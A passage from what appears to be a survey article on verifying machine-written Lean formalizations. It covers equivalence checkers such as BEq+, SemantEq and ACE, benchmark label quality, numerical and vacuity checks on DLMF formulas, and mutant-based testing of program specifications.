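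BEq+ replaces the language model with a fixed list of tactics, so it always gives the same answer and runs on an ordinary processor. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, describe three strategies, which BEq+ tries in order:

1. Run `exact?`, but accept the result only if it uses the assumed statement.
2. Match the conclusion of the goal with the conclusion of the assumed statement, then prove whatever assumptions that statement needs.
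3. Derive the conclusion of the assumed statement as an intermediate result, then prove the goal from it.

In the last two strategies, automatic tactics fill the remaining gaps.

To test such methods, Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 machine-written candidate formalizations of undergraduate exercises. Each comes with the exercise text, a reference formal statement and a human verdict on whether the candidate is faithful to the text. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%, while the first strategy alone had a precision of 100% and a recall of 30.9%. The published version of the paper is *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025).

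Even with a restricted search, BEq+ can still prove the reference without using the candidate, as Li and colleagues show with an exercise from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook. The reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space (a space with distances) lie inside open sets that are also disjoint. The candidate states only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is true by definition. BEq+ was supposed to derive the reference from this candidate, but it relied on a general library fact about separating closed sets. Its script names the candidate, but the finished proof doesn't use it.

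Yu and colleagues tested BEq+ with a better prover. Of the 2,236 well-formed ProofNetVerif pairs labeled "not equivalent", BEq+ accepted 2 with its usual tactics and 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna searching for proofs, so errors became more common but were still rare. Its acceptance rate for pairs they considered truly equivalent also rose, from 60.7% to 68.9%.

*ASSESS* (2025) says that proof-based methods can guarantee that two statements mean the same thing, and criticizes them mainly for missing too many equivalent pairs. Stronger provers miss fewer of these pairs, but they also make the guarantee less reliable unless the method limits which proofs count.

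### The four steps that SemantEq allows

SemantEq sets this limit before any prover runs. It calls two statements equivalent if each can be turned into the other by a chain of permitted steps, of which there are four kinds:

- Logical rearrangement changes the arrangement of a statement's basic claims and keeps the claims themselves. "n is even and positive" becomes "n is positive and even".
- Bridge rewriting replaces an expression by means of a library theorem, called a bridge, that states an equation or an "if and only if". The theorem x + y = y + x turns x + y = z into y + x = z.
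- A change of variables adds a variable or fills one in. "n² ≥ n for every natural number n" becomes "(k + 1)² ≥ k + 1 for every natural number k".
- Structural weakening makes a statement claim less. "n is even and positive" becomes "n is even". Adding a hypothesis is another weakening, and so is replacing a particular example by "there is".

Rearrangements and bridge rewrites can be undone. The other two kinds of step may lose information. The statement about k + 1 no longer covers n = 0, and "n is even" does not imply that n is positive. SemantEq therefore requires a chain in each direction, because a chain can lead from the reference to a candidate that claims less, but not from that candidate back to the reference.

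No step proves anything new, so a prover can't discard "5 is prime" and write down a different theorem. Li and colleagues prove a precise version of this for chains without bridges. Such a chain cannot turn "0 ≤ x for every natural number x" into "0 ≤ x and x = x for every natural number x", although both are true. They use the fact that steps other than bridges are valid whatever the symbols mean. If "≤" stood for a relation that always holds and "=" for one that never does, the shorter statement would be true and the longer one false, so no valid steps could lead from one to the other.

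Bridges are harder to justify because SemantEq assumes that when Mathlib states an equation or an "if and only if", mathematicians regard the two sides as saying the same thing. Li and colleagues admit that this isn't always true. Some bridges also hold only under certain conditions, and if any library proof could be used to satisfy those conditions, bridges could again connect any two theorems. Li and colleagues' programs therefore apply restrictions that aren't in the definition.

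### One pair in both directions

The first problem of the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad is to show that the average of the 90 numbers n sin n°, for n = 2, 4, …, 180, is 1/tan 1°. Write a₁, …, a₉₀ for these numbers. The reference statement divides their sum by 90, and the candidate divides each number by 90 before adding. The chain from the reference to the candidate is:

1. (1/90) · Σaᵢ = 1/tan 1° (the reference)
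2. (Σaᵢ)/90 = 1/tan 1°, by the library equation (1/a) · b = b/a
3. Σ(aᵢ/90) = 1/tan 1°, by the library equation for dividing a sum term by term (the candidate)

The same two equations, read from right to left, turn the candidate (line 3) into the reference (line 1). Neither equation contains sines or tangents, and the chain never proves the trigonometric identity. A prover that did not use the assumed statement would have to solve the Olympiad problem.

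The two directions of an equivalence proof sometimes need different steps. One example is the pair "P(n) for every natural number n" and "P(z) for every integer z with z ≥ 0". To get from the first statement to the second, a chain introduces a variable w for the nonnegative integers and substitutes w, converted to a natural number, for n. One bridge then removes the conversion, and another turns "every nonnegative integer w" into "every integer z, if z ≥ 0". In the other direction, substituting n for z would require a proof that n ≥ 0, and the steps are not allowed to bring in proofs from the library. The chain instead uses a bridge which states that the nonnegative integers are exactly the natural numbers converted to integers.

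### Auditing the proof term

People and models write a Lean proof as a script of tactics, from which Lean builds a proof term, the complete derivation that the kernel checks. A script can mention a statement without using it, as BEq+'s script did in the Rudin example, but the proof term shows which facts the proof depends on.

Li and colleagues built a program, SemantEq-Eval, that searches for chains without a language model and takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop. It checks each direction with four audits:

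- Before the search, it tries to prove parts of the goal without the assumed statement. If the reference says that √2 is irrational and the candidate adds "and 2 + 2 = 4", this audit finds that the added part is provable by itself and rejects the pair.
- It goes through the facts in the proof term and admits only the assumed statement, rules of logic, bridges and a short list of harmless facts.
- It rejects a proof that reaches its conclusion by way of a contradiction, which would let unrelated false statements pass.
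- It repeats the successful step without the assumed statement and rejects the proof if the step still works.

To test the audits, Li and colleagues collected 100 non-equivalent pairs. Half came from ProofNetVerif, and they built the other half by adding or substituting claims that are easy to prove. The table shows how many pairs each program wrongly accepted.

| Type of pair | Pairs | SemantEq-Eval | SemantEq-Eval without audits | BEq+ |
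|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ProofNetVerif | 50 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Candidate adds a claim | 18 | 0 | 17 | 18 |
| Different theorem about the same objects | 14 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Unrelated true fact | 14 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Contradictory assumptions | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 35 | 54 |

BEq+'s 54 errors are not an estimate of how often it fails in practice, because the ProofNetVerif half deliberately includes all ten pairs from the test data that BEq+ wrongly accepts, and the constructed pairs imitate the failures that the audits target. The column without audits is more informative. SemantEq-Eval's restricted search would still accept about a third of these pairs without them, nearly half of those because of an added claim. An added claim is also the most likely of these errors in ordinary use, because a model that formalizes an exercise rarely produces an unrelated theorem.

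### Results on ProofNetVerif

Li and colleagues compared the two programs on 1,303 pairs from the test half of ProofNetVerif. They also reviewed the pairs labeled "equivalent" and relabeled 102 of them "not equivalent".

| Labels | Program | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 471 | 0 of 832 | 100% | 51.4% |
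| Published | BEq+ | 230 of 471 | 8 of 832 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| After review | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 369 | 0 of 934 | 100% | 65.6% |
| After review | BEq+ | 228 of 369 | 10 of 934 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

SemantEq-Eval outperforms BEq+ under both sets of labels, and its accepted-error rate was zero, compared with about 4% for BEq+. With no errors in 242 acceptances, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, or somewhat higher, because many candidates formalize the same exercise and so their results aren't independent. Li and colleagues know of one mistake the program made in the other half of ProofNetVerif, where the candidate puts an ordering on a space and never uses it.

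The gain in recall after the review should be interpreted more cautiously. Of the 102 changed labels, 88 belong to pairs that the reviewers examined because Li and colleagues' own programs had failed to accept them. Reviewing a program's rejections can turn the program's misses into correct rejections, but it can hardly reveal a wrong acceptance. BEq+ benefits almost as much, since it had accepted only 2 of the 102, so comparing the programs' recall is fairer than relying on either figure alone.

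Even after the review, SemantEq-Eval rejects about a third of the equivalent pairs, and more computing time barely helps. On a slightly larger set of 407 equivalent pairs, nearly nine times as much processor time raised recall from 65.4% to 66.1%, a gain of three pairs. Many of the missing proofs require a new object or a connection that Mathlib doesn't state, and the search isn't designed to find either.

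### A language model writes the proofs

A language model can supply the proofs, but it can also prove both directions for statements that don't mean the same thing. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 511 pairs, of which 407 were equivalent after the review and 104 were not, and asked for a proof in each direction. They used four prompts. One asked for the shortest proof by any route, and another required only a correct proof. With these two prompts, the model proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, respectively. The other two told it to derive the goal from the assumed statement, and one of these also asked it to proceed by rewriting where possible.

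One exercise concerns the center of a group, the set of elements that commute with every element. In the reference, the center of a product of two groups has the same structure as the product of their centers, while in the candidate the two are equal as sets. The model's two-line proof of the candidate first names the assumed statement, then proves the goal with a library theorem. Lean would accept the proof without the first line.

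A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, reads the proof terms of such proofs and checks that the assumed statement contributes to every part. It also checks how a proof applies the assumed statement. In one case, the model applied a theorem about arbitrary ordered sets to logical propositions, ordered by implication, and used the result to prove a more general theorem. The proof was valid, but the audit rejected it because propositions were unrelated to the goal.

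With the better of the two stricter prompts, the audit accepted both directions for 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%). For 57 of the 77 pairs it missed, the audit rejected a proof that Lean accepted, and for the other 20 the model failed to prove at least one direction. Recall would be 65% against the published labels, which counted all 511 pairs as equivalent.

The audit accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs with any prompt, but at most 16 of those pairs were a real test of the audit. The other 88 went to the reviewers after the audit had approved at most one direction, so it had already failed to accept them when they received their new labels. With no errors in 16 pairs, the true rate of wrong acceptances among such pairs could be as high as 17%.

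Still, separating the search for a proof from the decision to accept it is an improvement. With BEq+, a new prover changes what acceptance means, because it may prove each statement on its own instead of deriving one from the other. A fixed audit keeps the standard the same, even if a better prover can find more acceptable proofs. The audit also identifies which rule a rejected proof broke, so a person can look at that part of the two statements.

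### Comparing premises with premises and conclusions with conclusions

Yu and colleagues restrict the form of the statements instead of the proofs. Their structure-aware equivalence first sorts each statement into variables, premises and a conclusion, then matches the variables between the two statements. Under that matching, the premises must be equivalent, and so must the conclusions. For example, "if x > 0, then x + y > 0" matches "if b > 0, then a + b > 0" when x corresponds to b and y to a. If there are no premises, the two sides of an equation or inequality must match separately. By this rule, a < b does not match a + 1 < b + 1, although each implies the other.

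ACE labels each pair of statements equivalent, inequivalent or inconclusive. BEq+ has no inconclusive verdict and reports every failed search as a rejection. On 50 pairs of unrelated theorems, BEq+ accepted 94–96% as equivalent and ACE accepted none. Another 50 pairs differed slightly in meaning, for example by an extra assumption that a group is commutative. ACE called 74% of these inequivalent and the rest inconclusive. LeanScorer, which uses a language model to score how well a formal statement matches the text, accepted 42% of the same 50 pairs.

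But the problem of trivially equivalent theorems can return when conclusions are compared. For example, "if n > 0, then n + 0 = n" and "if n > 0, then n · 1 = n" have the same premise, and both conclusions are true without it. Lean can therefore prove each conclusion from the other, which makes the two statements equivalent under the published definition. The unrelated pairs in Yu and colleagues' paper don't test this, because each pair combines statements about different kinds of objects, such as numbers and sets.

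ACE can also label two statements inequivalent when they mean the same thing. In one pair, the reference assumes that x is nilpotent, and the candidate assumes that some power of x is 0, which is the definition of nilpotent. ACE labels them inequivalent because it counts the exponent as an additional variable. An "inequivalent" verdict therefore shows only that the parts of the two statements don't match.

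### What the human labels measure

Before testing ACE, Yu and colleagues re-examined the 1,127 well-formed pairs that ProofNetVerif labels equivalent, asking whether a single sentence of ordinary mathematics could faithfully describe both formal statements. GPT-6 Astra proposed an answer for each pair, and people checked the answers, upholding 787 labels and questioning 340 (30%). The statements in the questioned pairs differed in their conclusion (134 pairs), kind of object (111), assumptions (52), quantifiers (26) or logical form (17).

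ACE accepted 57–59% of the 787 upheld pairs and classified about 32% as inequivalent. It accepted 0.3% of the 340 questioned pairs. BEq+ with its usual tactics accepted 60.7% of the upheld pairs and 2.4% of the questioned ones. Both programs treated the questioned pairs much like those labeled "not equivalent", which suggests that the reviewers found real differences.

These differences don't always make the human labels wrong, because the annotators of ProofNetVerif judged whether a candidate is faithful to the text, while an equivalence check compares it with the reference. In another exercise from Rudin's book, the reference covers partially ordered sets, in which some elements may not be comparable. The candidate covers only sets in which any two elements can be compared, which is what Rudin means by an ordered set. Li and colleagues changed this label to "not equivalent" but acknowledge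 that the candidate is a faithful reading of the exercise.

One of the questioned pairs seems to have a faithful candidate and a faulty reference. It concerns a ring R (a set with addition and multiplication) in which x³ = x for every x. The candidate states that ab = ba for all a and b in R, which is evidently the intended claim. The reference states that a commutative ring structure exists on R. As in o3's statement about groups, the operations of this structure need not be R's own. Every nonempty set has such a structure, so the reference is true of every ring, even without the assumption that x³ = x.

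The recall of an equivalence checker thus depends heavily on who decides what counts as equivalent. Li and colleagues' review raised the recall of both programs by 13 or 14 percentage points, whereas the programs differ by only 3 or 4. Both reviews also covered only pairs labeled "equivalent", so pairs wrongly labeled "not equivalent" remain. Yu and colleagues mention a candidate that assumes a group has 1,365 elements and also that it has at least 2. The second assumption follows from the first, but the pair is labeled "not equivalent".

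### A reference can be wrong, and a rejection proves little

New mathematics usually has no reference formalization to compare with. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) formalized 175 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that had no earlier Lean version, and had to rely on language models to judge the results.

If the reference statement is wrong, comparing candidates with it can give the wrong verdict. A candidate that repeated the faulty claim about rings would pass every method described here, and the faithful candidate should fail. Poiroux and colleagues found errors in 118 (32%) of the reference statements in the existing Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, the 371 exercises on which ProofNetVerif is based. They corrected these, but the ring example suggests that some errors remain.

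A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance, because it means only that the program found no acceptable proof. In the ProofNetVerif test, 127 of SemantEq-Eval's 1,061 rejections (12%) were equivalent pairs, but most of the candidates in that test were unfaithful. Suppose a better formalizer produces 1,000 statements, of which 200 are unfaithful. If SemantEq-Eval rejects all 200 and, as in the test, 34% of the faithful ones, it rejects about 475 statements, of which about 275 (58%) are faithful.

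## Numerical tests of formulas: the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions in Lean

A program can test a formula such as sin 2x = 2 sin x cos x by choosing a value for x, computing both sides and comparing the results. If they differ, the formula is false. This test doesn't require a reference statement, as an equivalence proof does, or a careful reader, as a back-translation does.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use this test while translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF) into Lean. The DLMF is an online reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its nearly 9,000 numbered equations describe functions such as the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions and complex numbers. AI agents have so far stated 1,326 of the equations in Lean and proved 1,142, but only 641 have passed the checks for faithfulness.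 At least 501 statements have therefore been proved but not confirmed to match the DLMF.

### Testing a formula at sample points

*FunGrim* (Johansson, 2020) describes an earlier database of formulas and a program that tests each formula by evaluating it at sample values that satisfy its assumptions. Given √(x²) = x for all real numbers x, the program finds that the formula holds at 0, 1/2, √2, π and 1 but fails at −1/2, where the left side is 1/2. This failure refutes the formula, though no number of successful tests would have proved it.

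The first run exposed errors in 24 of 2,618 entries. Four formulas were false and six had wrong assumptions, such as a range that began at −1/e instead of 1/e. The rest had wrong metadata or malformed expressions. Johansson estimates that the program could effectively test only about three quarters of the database.

Tests of the DLMF itself produced many more false alarms. In *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems*, Cohl, Greiner-Petter and Schubotz (2018) translated 4,078 formulas for Maple, a program that manipulates formulas. This line of work exposed a wrong sign in the DLMF that was also in its printed edition. In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to the whole DLMF and to Mathematica, a similar program. In Mathematica, 784 formulas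 passed the numerical test and 1,784 failed. Most failures came from the choice of test values, because the DLMF often states restrictions on those values in the surrounding prose, which the program could not read. Even among 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already confirmed by algebra, 94 (7.6%) failed the numerical test.

A Lean statement must contain all its assumptions, so a missing restriction is an error in the statement. A numerical failure is therefore stronger evidence against a Lean statement than against a formula in a reference work, as long as the program computes the right functions.

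### The checks on each Lean statement

Mei and Douglas combine the numerical test with three other checks:

- Direct comparison: GPT-5.5 reads the Lean statement next to the source and decides whether they match.
- Back-translation: Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the statement into English. It sees the definitions involved but no comments. GPT-5.5 then compares the English with the source and with a list of restrictions from earlier in the DLMF.
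- Numerical check: a program converts the statement into calls to mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. It samples points from the stated domain and compares the two sides. For approximations that become exact only in a limit, it looks at how the ratio or the error behaves.
- Vacuity check: a program tests whether one of Lean's simplest proof commands proves the statement at once. If a finished proof exists, the program also replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. A proof that still works never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

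A statement counts as verified if GPT-5.5 labels it faithful in both comparisons and neither of the other checks fails. The numerical check cannot be applied to many statements, and these can pass without it.

### When a Lean function is tied to the wrong routine

mpmath does not run Lean's definitions. Someone has to tie each Lean function to an mpmath routine that computes the same thing. In the DLMF library, each function has one definition, and the tie belongs to that definition. Every theorem about the function then tests the same tie, so a wrong one should make many true identities fail and attract attention.

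Numerical tests can easily go wrong on functions with several possible values. Greiner-Petter and colleagues note that the inverse cotangent of −1/2 is about 2.03 in Maple and −1.11 in Mathematica. Each value is correct under that program's convention. If a Lean definition followed one convention and the numerical routine followed the other, a true theorem would fail the test. When Mei and Douglas adapted their program to other people's Lean projects, four of its 12 numerical alarms were false alarms of this kind.

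A wrong translation can also make a test pass. In the DLMF formula d²f/dx² = d/dx (df/dx), Greiner-Petter and colleagues' program treated the function f as a constant. Both sides became zero, so the test passed without checking the formula. Similarly, if someone defines a function wrongly in Lean but maps it to the correct mpmath routine, the test checks the formula the author intended instead of the one in the file, and can miss the mistake.

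Lean's conventions for undefined values cause a related problem. The DLMF states Γ(z)Γ(1 − z) = π/sin(πz) for every z that is not an integer. In Lean, the equation also holds at the integers, because Lean sets both sides to zero there. mpmath raises an error at the integers, so it cannot test a statement at the points where Lean's conventions matter.

Lean can sometimes run the test itself, which makes a tie unnecessary. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a checker inside Lean that tries small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10. It reported 79 counterexamples in collections with 10,318 entries, some of them copies of the same problem. Each counterexample is a proof that the formal statement is false. The method works only for statements that Lean can decide by computation, which excludes most formulas about real and complex functions.

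The ties are also less mechanical outside the DLMF library. Mei and Douglas list 3,961 paid model calls for the numerical check on 1,539 statements, so language models apparently wrote part of the test code. The numerical check cost about 20 cents per statement, more than five times as much as a direct comparison by GPT-5.5.

### Fewer accepted errors, more false alarms

Mei and Douglas compared their combined check with other methods on three labeled datasets:

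- The DLMF set mixes library statements with deliberately altered versions and past mistakes.
- The textbook set comes from an earlier release of Zhang and colleagues' collection. Its labels are GPT-5.2's grades.
- ProofNet consists of undergraduate exercises, with labels from a separate audit.

The table shows results for the combined check, GPT-5.5 as a single judge, and LeanScorer, which also uses GPT-5.5 but judges each part of a statement separately.

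| Dataset | Method | Accepted | Accepted but incorrect | Accepted-error rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLMF (182 correct, 289 incorrect) | Combined check | 105 | 5 | 4.8% | 45.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 178 | 28 | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| | LeanScorer | 93 | 10 | 10.8% | 54.4% |
| Textbooks (245 correct, 106 incorrect) | Combined check | 154 | 3 | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 227 | 10 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
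| | LeanScorer | 175 | 7 | 4.0% | 31.4% |
| ProofNet (163 correct, 204 incorrect) | Combined check | 153 | 14 | 9.2% | 14.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 176 | 26 | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| | LeanScorer | 135 | 17 | 12.6% | 27.6% |

The combined check has the lowest accepted-error rate everywhere. Mei and Douglas use this rate as their main measure, but like Amazon's soundness score, it favors strict methods. An extra reason to reject lowers the rate whenever it removes a larger share of the incorrect statements than of the correct ones, no matter how many correct ones it removes. At its strictest setting, FormalAlign, a model trained to score how well a formula matches a text, accepted nothing on ProofNet and so had no accepted errors.

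The lower rate comes with more rejections of correct statements, and the balance differs between datasets. Compared with GPT-5.5 alone, the combined check accepted 12 fewer incorrect statements on ProofNet and rejected 11 more correct ones, which many users would find acceptable. On the DLMF set it accepted 23 fewer incorrect statements and rejected 50 more correct ones, and on the textbook set it accepted 7 fewer and rejected 66 more. Mei and Douglas consider false alarms acceptable because AI agents review the rejected statements first and pass only the difficult cases to a person.

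Strictness does not explain the whole advantage, because the combined check beat LeanScorer on both measures on the DLMF set and ProofNet. A fairer comparison with GPT-5.5 would make the single judge equally strict, for example by asking it several times and accepting a statement only if it approves every time. Mei and Douglas don't report such a test.

The large gap between GPT-5.5 and the combined check on the DLMF set comes mostly from 100 past mistakes in the library's error log. The numerical and vacuity checks had found 76 of these mistakes in the first place, so they were bound to do well on them. The published breakdown implies that the combined check rejected all 100, while GPT-5.5 accepted between 15 and 20. Without these 100 statements, GPT-5.5's accepted-error rate would be between 5% and 8%, close to the combined check's 4.8%. The gaps on the other two datasets are small enough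 that chance could explain them.

The false alarms on the DLMF set are also surprising. The set includes 99 correct theorems that had already been marked "verified" after comparisons by language models, and the breakdown implies that the combined check rejected about half of them. Either the judges' verdicts change from run to run, or the experiment applied stricter checks than those used to build the library.

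It is also unclear whether the published figures include the direct comparison. GPT-5.5 as a single judge rejected one altered statement that the combined check accepted, which would be impossible if the combined check had used the same verdict.

In each of the three datasets, between 30% and 61% of the statements are incorrect. If a better formalizer got only 10% wrong and the ProofNet rates still held, the accepted-error rate would be 0.9% for the combined check and 1.5% for GPT-5.5. Of the combined check's rejections, 59% would be false alarms.

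### Forty-one true alarms on statements labeled correct

The numerical check looks much better when experts review the statements it rejects. On the textbook set it rejected 76 statements, 41 of which had the label "correct", and the experts found a real defect in all 41. They counted 37 defects in the source texts and 8 in the translations, which add up to more than 41 presumably because some statements had both. The comparisons by language models were much worse at finding faulty sources. Of the 43 source defects that the combined check found, 31 came from the numerical check alone.

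One of the faulty sources concerns a function f that is holomorphic (differentiable as a complex function) around the unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. The text claims that a single constant C satisfies

|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. The Lean version makes the same claim. To refute it, take f(z) = e^z and m = 1. All derivatives of e^z equal 1 at zero, so the sum is 1 + z and the left side is |z|. The claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which means that C must be at least 1/|z|. At z = 0.1 this requires C ≥ 10, and at z = 0.001 it requires C ≥ 1,000. No constant is large enough for all z.

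A computer can calculate such values, but a finite list of them only shows the trend and cannot rule out a constant. The short argument about 1/|z| rules it out. The bound would be true if f(z)/f(0) replaced the 1, because the sum approximates that function.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, LeanScorer and FormalAlign all correctly accepted the Lean statement as faithful, since it makes the same false claim as the book. The numerical check tests whether a statement is true, not whether it is faithful. A false statement needs attention whether the author or the formalizer made the mistake, but telling which requires checking the source. Zhang and colleagues now mark 18 of the 227 statements in their current release as defective, because these are false as written or lost their context during extraction.

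This also affects the 38.4% false-alarm rate on the textbook set, which counts alarms about faulty sources as mistakes. The experts judged only 35 of the alarms on statements labeled correct to be unjustified. If statements with confirmed defects are no longer counted as correct, the rate falls to about 19%. But the experts reviewed only rejected statements, so the accepted ones may contain uncounted defects.

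The numerical check also helped confirm misprints in the DLMF. Equation 20.13.5 equated a sum with the theta function θ₄, one of four closely related functions. At one test point the sum is 1.5982, but the printed expression for it is 0.3972. The function θ₂ matches the sum to more than 25 decimal places. The DLMF's editors have corrected this equation and two others that Mei and Douglas reported.

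### Contradictory assumptions about the zeros of a Fresnel integral

The Fresnel integral C(z) = ∫₀ᶻ cos(πt²/2) dt comes from optics. According to the DLMF, it has infinitely many zeros in the first quadrant, where the real and imaginary parts of z are both positive. The DLMF lists these zeros in order of increasing absolute value and gives approximate formulas for the nth one.

The Lean theorem assumed that a list contains all the zeros in the first quadrant and that their real parts strictly increase. The formalizer had thus replaced the absolute value with the real part. No such list exists:

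1. If x + iy is a zero, so is its mirror image y + ix.
2. The DLMF's formulas put the first zero near 1.73 + 0.31i and the tenth near 6.25 + 0.15i. Further along the list, the imaginary parts approach 0.
3. The mirror images, near 0.31 + 1.73i and 0.15 + 6.25i, are also in the first quadrant, and their real parts approach 0.
4. A list with increasing real parts must begin with the smallest one. But whichever zero comes first, some mirror image has a smaller real part.

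The theorem is therefore vacuous, and Lean accepted a proof of it. Every judge in the comparison called the statement faithful. The mistake is understandable, because "in increasing order" looks right and the contradiction depends on a symmetry that the statement does not mention. Only the vacuity check rejected it. But Mei and Douglas built that check because of this case, after somebody noticed the contradiction while reviewing the proof, so its success here is no evidence that it would find other contradictions.

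Replacing "real part" with "absolute value" would not repair the theorem. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a complete list still could not be strictly increasing. The DLMF's wording leaves it to the reader to ignore the mirror images. A correct Lean version has to exclude them, for example by listing only the zeros whose imaginary part is smaller than their real part.

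Checking for vacuity before a proof exists is harder. The checker by Ammanamanchi and colleagues uses Lean's automatic tactics to try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. It can catch a pair such as x < 0 and x > 0, but a contradiction like the one about Fresnel zeros depends on facts that the tactics would have to find. The test with a placeholder conclusion works only on a finished proof, and the textbook set and ProofNet include none. Mei and Douglas could therefore test those two sets only for trivial proofs. Ten of the 23 alarms on the textbook set were false, because a correct statement can also have a one-line proof.

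### What sampling misses

If a formula fails on a fraction p of its domain, n random points all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 100 points miss every failure 37% of the time. A formula that fails only at isolated points has p = 0, so random sampling will practically never refute it. For example, x/x = 1 is false in Lean only at x = 0, where x/x is 0.

A tester can manually add values where a formula is likely to fail. Johansson's program tries 0 first in the example with √(x²). Greiner-Petter and colleagues instead chose ten standard values that exclude 0, 1 and −1, because many functions are undefined there and would cause false alarms. But the excluded values are also the most likely to expose a forgotten exception.

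Sampling cannot detect a domain that is too narrow. Suppose the source states √(x²) = x for all x ≥ 0 and the Lean version requires x > 1. Every point the program samples satisfies the formula, so the statement passes even though it covers fewer values of x than the source. Mei and Douglas call this a common failure. In general, a true statement passes even if it differs from the source, so someone still has to compare the two.

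The numerical check caught 111 of the 160 altered statements in the DLMF set, but it caught none of the 20 with contradictory assumptions, because those assumptions leave no points to sample. Back-translation caught all 20, probably because a deliberately inserted contradiction is easier to see than the one about Fresnel zeros.

Many statements do not have two sides to evaluate, and the numerical check skips definitions, most limits and infinite sums. A program can add up the first thousand terms of a series, but without a bound on the remaining terms, a small discrepancy could come from either an error in the formula or the omitted terms.

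For such statements, a person may have to construct the counterexample. The AI agents behind *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, kept trying to prove three false statements that had survived several rounds of their own review. Each time they left a "sorry" in the proof and proposed a more drastic rewrite. A person found the errors by working out counterexamples. One of the statements used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. This works if the curve only rises or only falls and the rectangle is as high as the curve's taller end, but this curve both rises and falls.

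## Testing a specification on generated examples: programs and logic puzzles

A specification formally describes what a program must do. It usually consists of a precondition, which defines which inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines which outputs are correct for each input. Sampling a theorem's formula at many points can show that the formula is false, but a specification is not true or false by itself, so a tester takes inputs with known correct outputs and checks whether the specification accepts those outputs and rejects wrong ones.

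### Sorting a list

Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, so the right output for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3]. The postcondition "the output is in order" accepts [1, 2, 3], but it also accepts the empty list, so a verifier could prove that a program that always returns an empty list is correct. Adding "the output has the same elements as the input" rules out the empty list but still allows [1, 2, 2, 3]. Changing this to "the same elements with the same counts" leaves only [1, 2, 3].

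Two rates describe how a specification does on such tests:

acceptance rate = right outputs that the specification accepts / right outputs tested

rejection rate = wrong outputs that the specification rejects / wrong outputs tested

A faithful specification has an acceptance rate and a rejection rate of 100%. A postcondition that allows everything also accepts 100% of the correct outputs, but it rejects none of the wrong ones. Testers often make the wrong outputs by altering correct ones, and call the results mutants. The table shows five wrong outputs for the input [3, 1, 2].

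| Output | In order | In order, same elements | In order, same elements and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2, 4] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2, 2, 3] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 2] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Rejection rate | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The rejection rate depends heavily on the choice of mutants. If a tester made mutants only by shuffling the correct output, they would be the five other arrangements of 1, 2 and 3. The postcondition "in order" rejects all five, so it would score 100% despite being the weakest.

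A specification can be both too strict about inputs and too loose about outputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for the method that excluded valid inputs such as "+" and, for a lowercase letter, required only that the result be some capital letter. A verifier confirmed that the method meets this specification.

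### Where the wrong outputs come from

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, altered outputs mechanically, for example by adding a small number to an integer or dropping an element from a list. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a method that instead alters a correct program and keeps any output that differs from the original program's. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, such as off-by-one results, and the fraction that the specification rejects serves as a training reward.

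An altered output can still be correct. If the task is to find the elements that two lists share, and the expected answer is [4, 5], then [5, 4] is usually correct too. A faithful specification can correctly accept such outputs, so it may reject fewer than 100% of altered outputs.

A tester can do without mutants by proving that the specification allows only the expected output, as *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) does. For the full sorting specification and the input [3, 1, 2], this proof rules out every wrong output at once. But as Lahiri points out, the proof fails for a correct specification that allows both [4, 5] and [5, 4].

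Many specifications contain phrases such as "for every number" that a computer cannot run directly, so the tester uses a verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts an output. If the proof fails, the output may be wrong, or the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists. For instance, proving that 97 is prime requires trying every possible divisor, which a verifier may not do unless instructed to. *Spec-Harness* reports an experiment in which even an empty specification, which allows everything, had a rejection rate of 9% because the verifier could not complete a routine check on one of the altered programs.

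### Specifications written by language models

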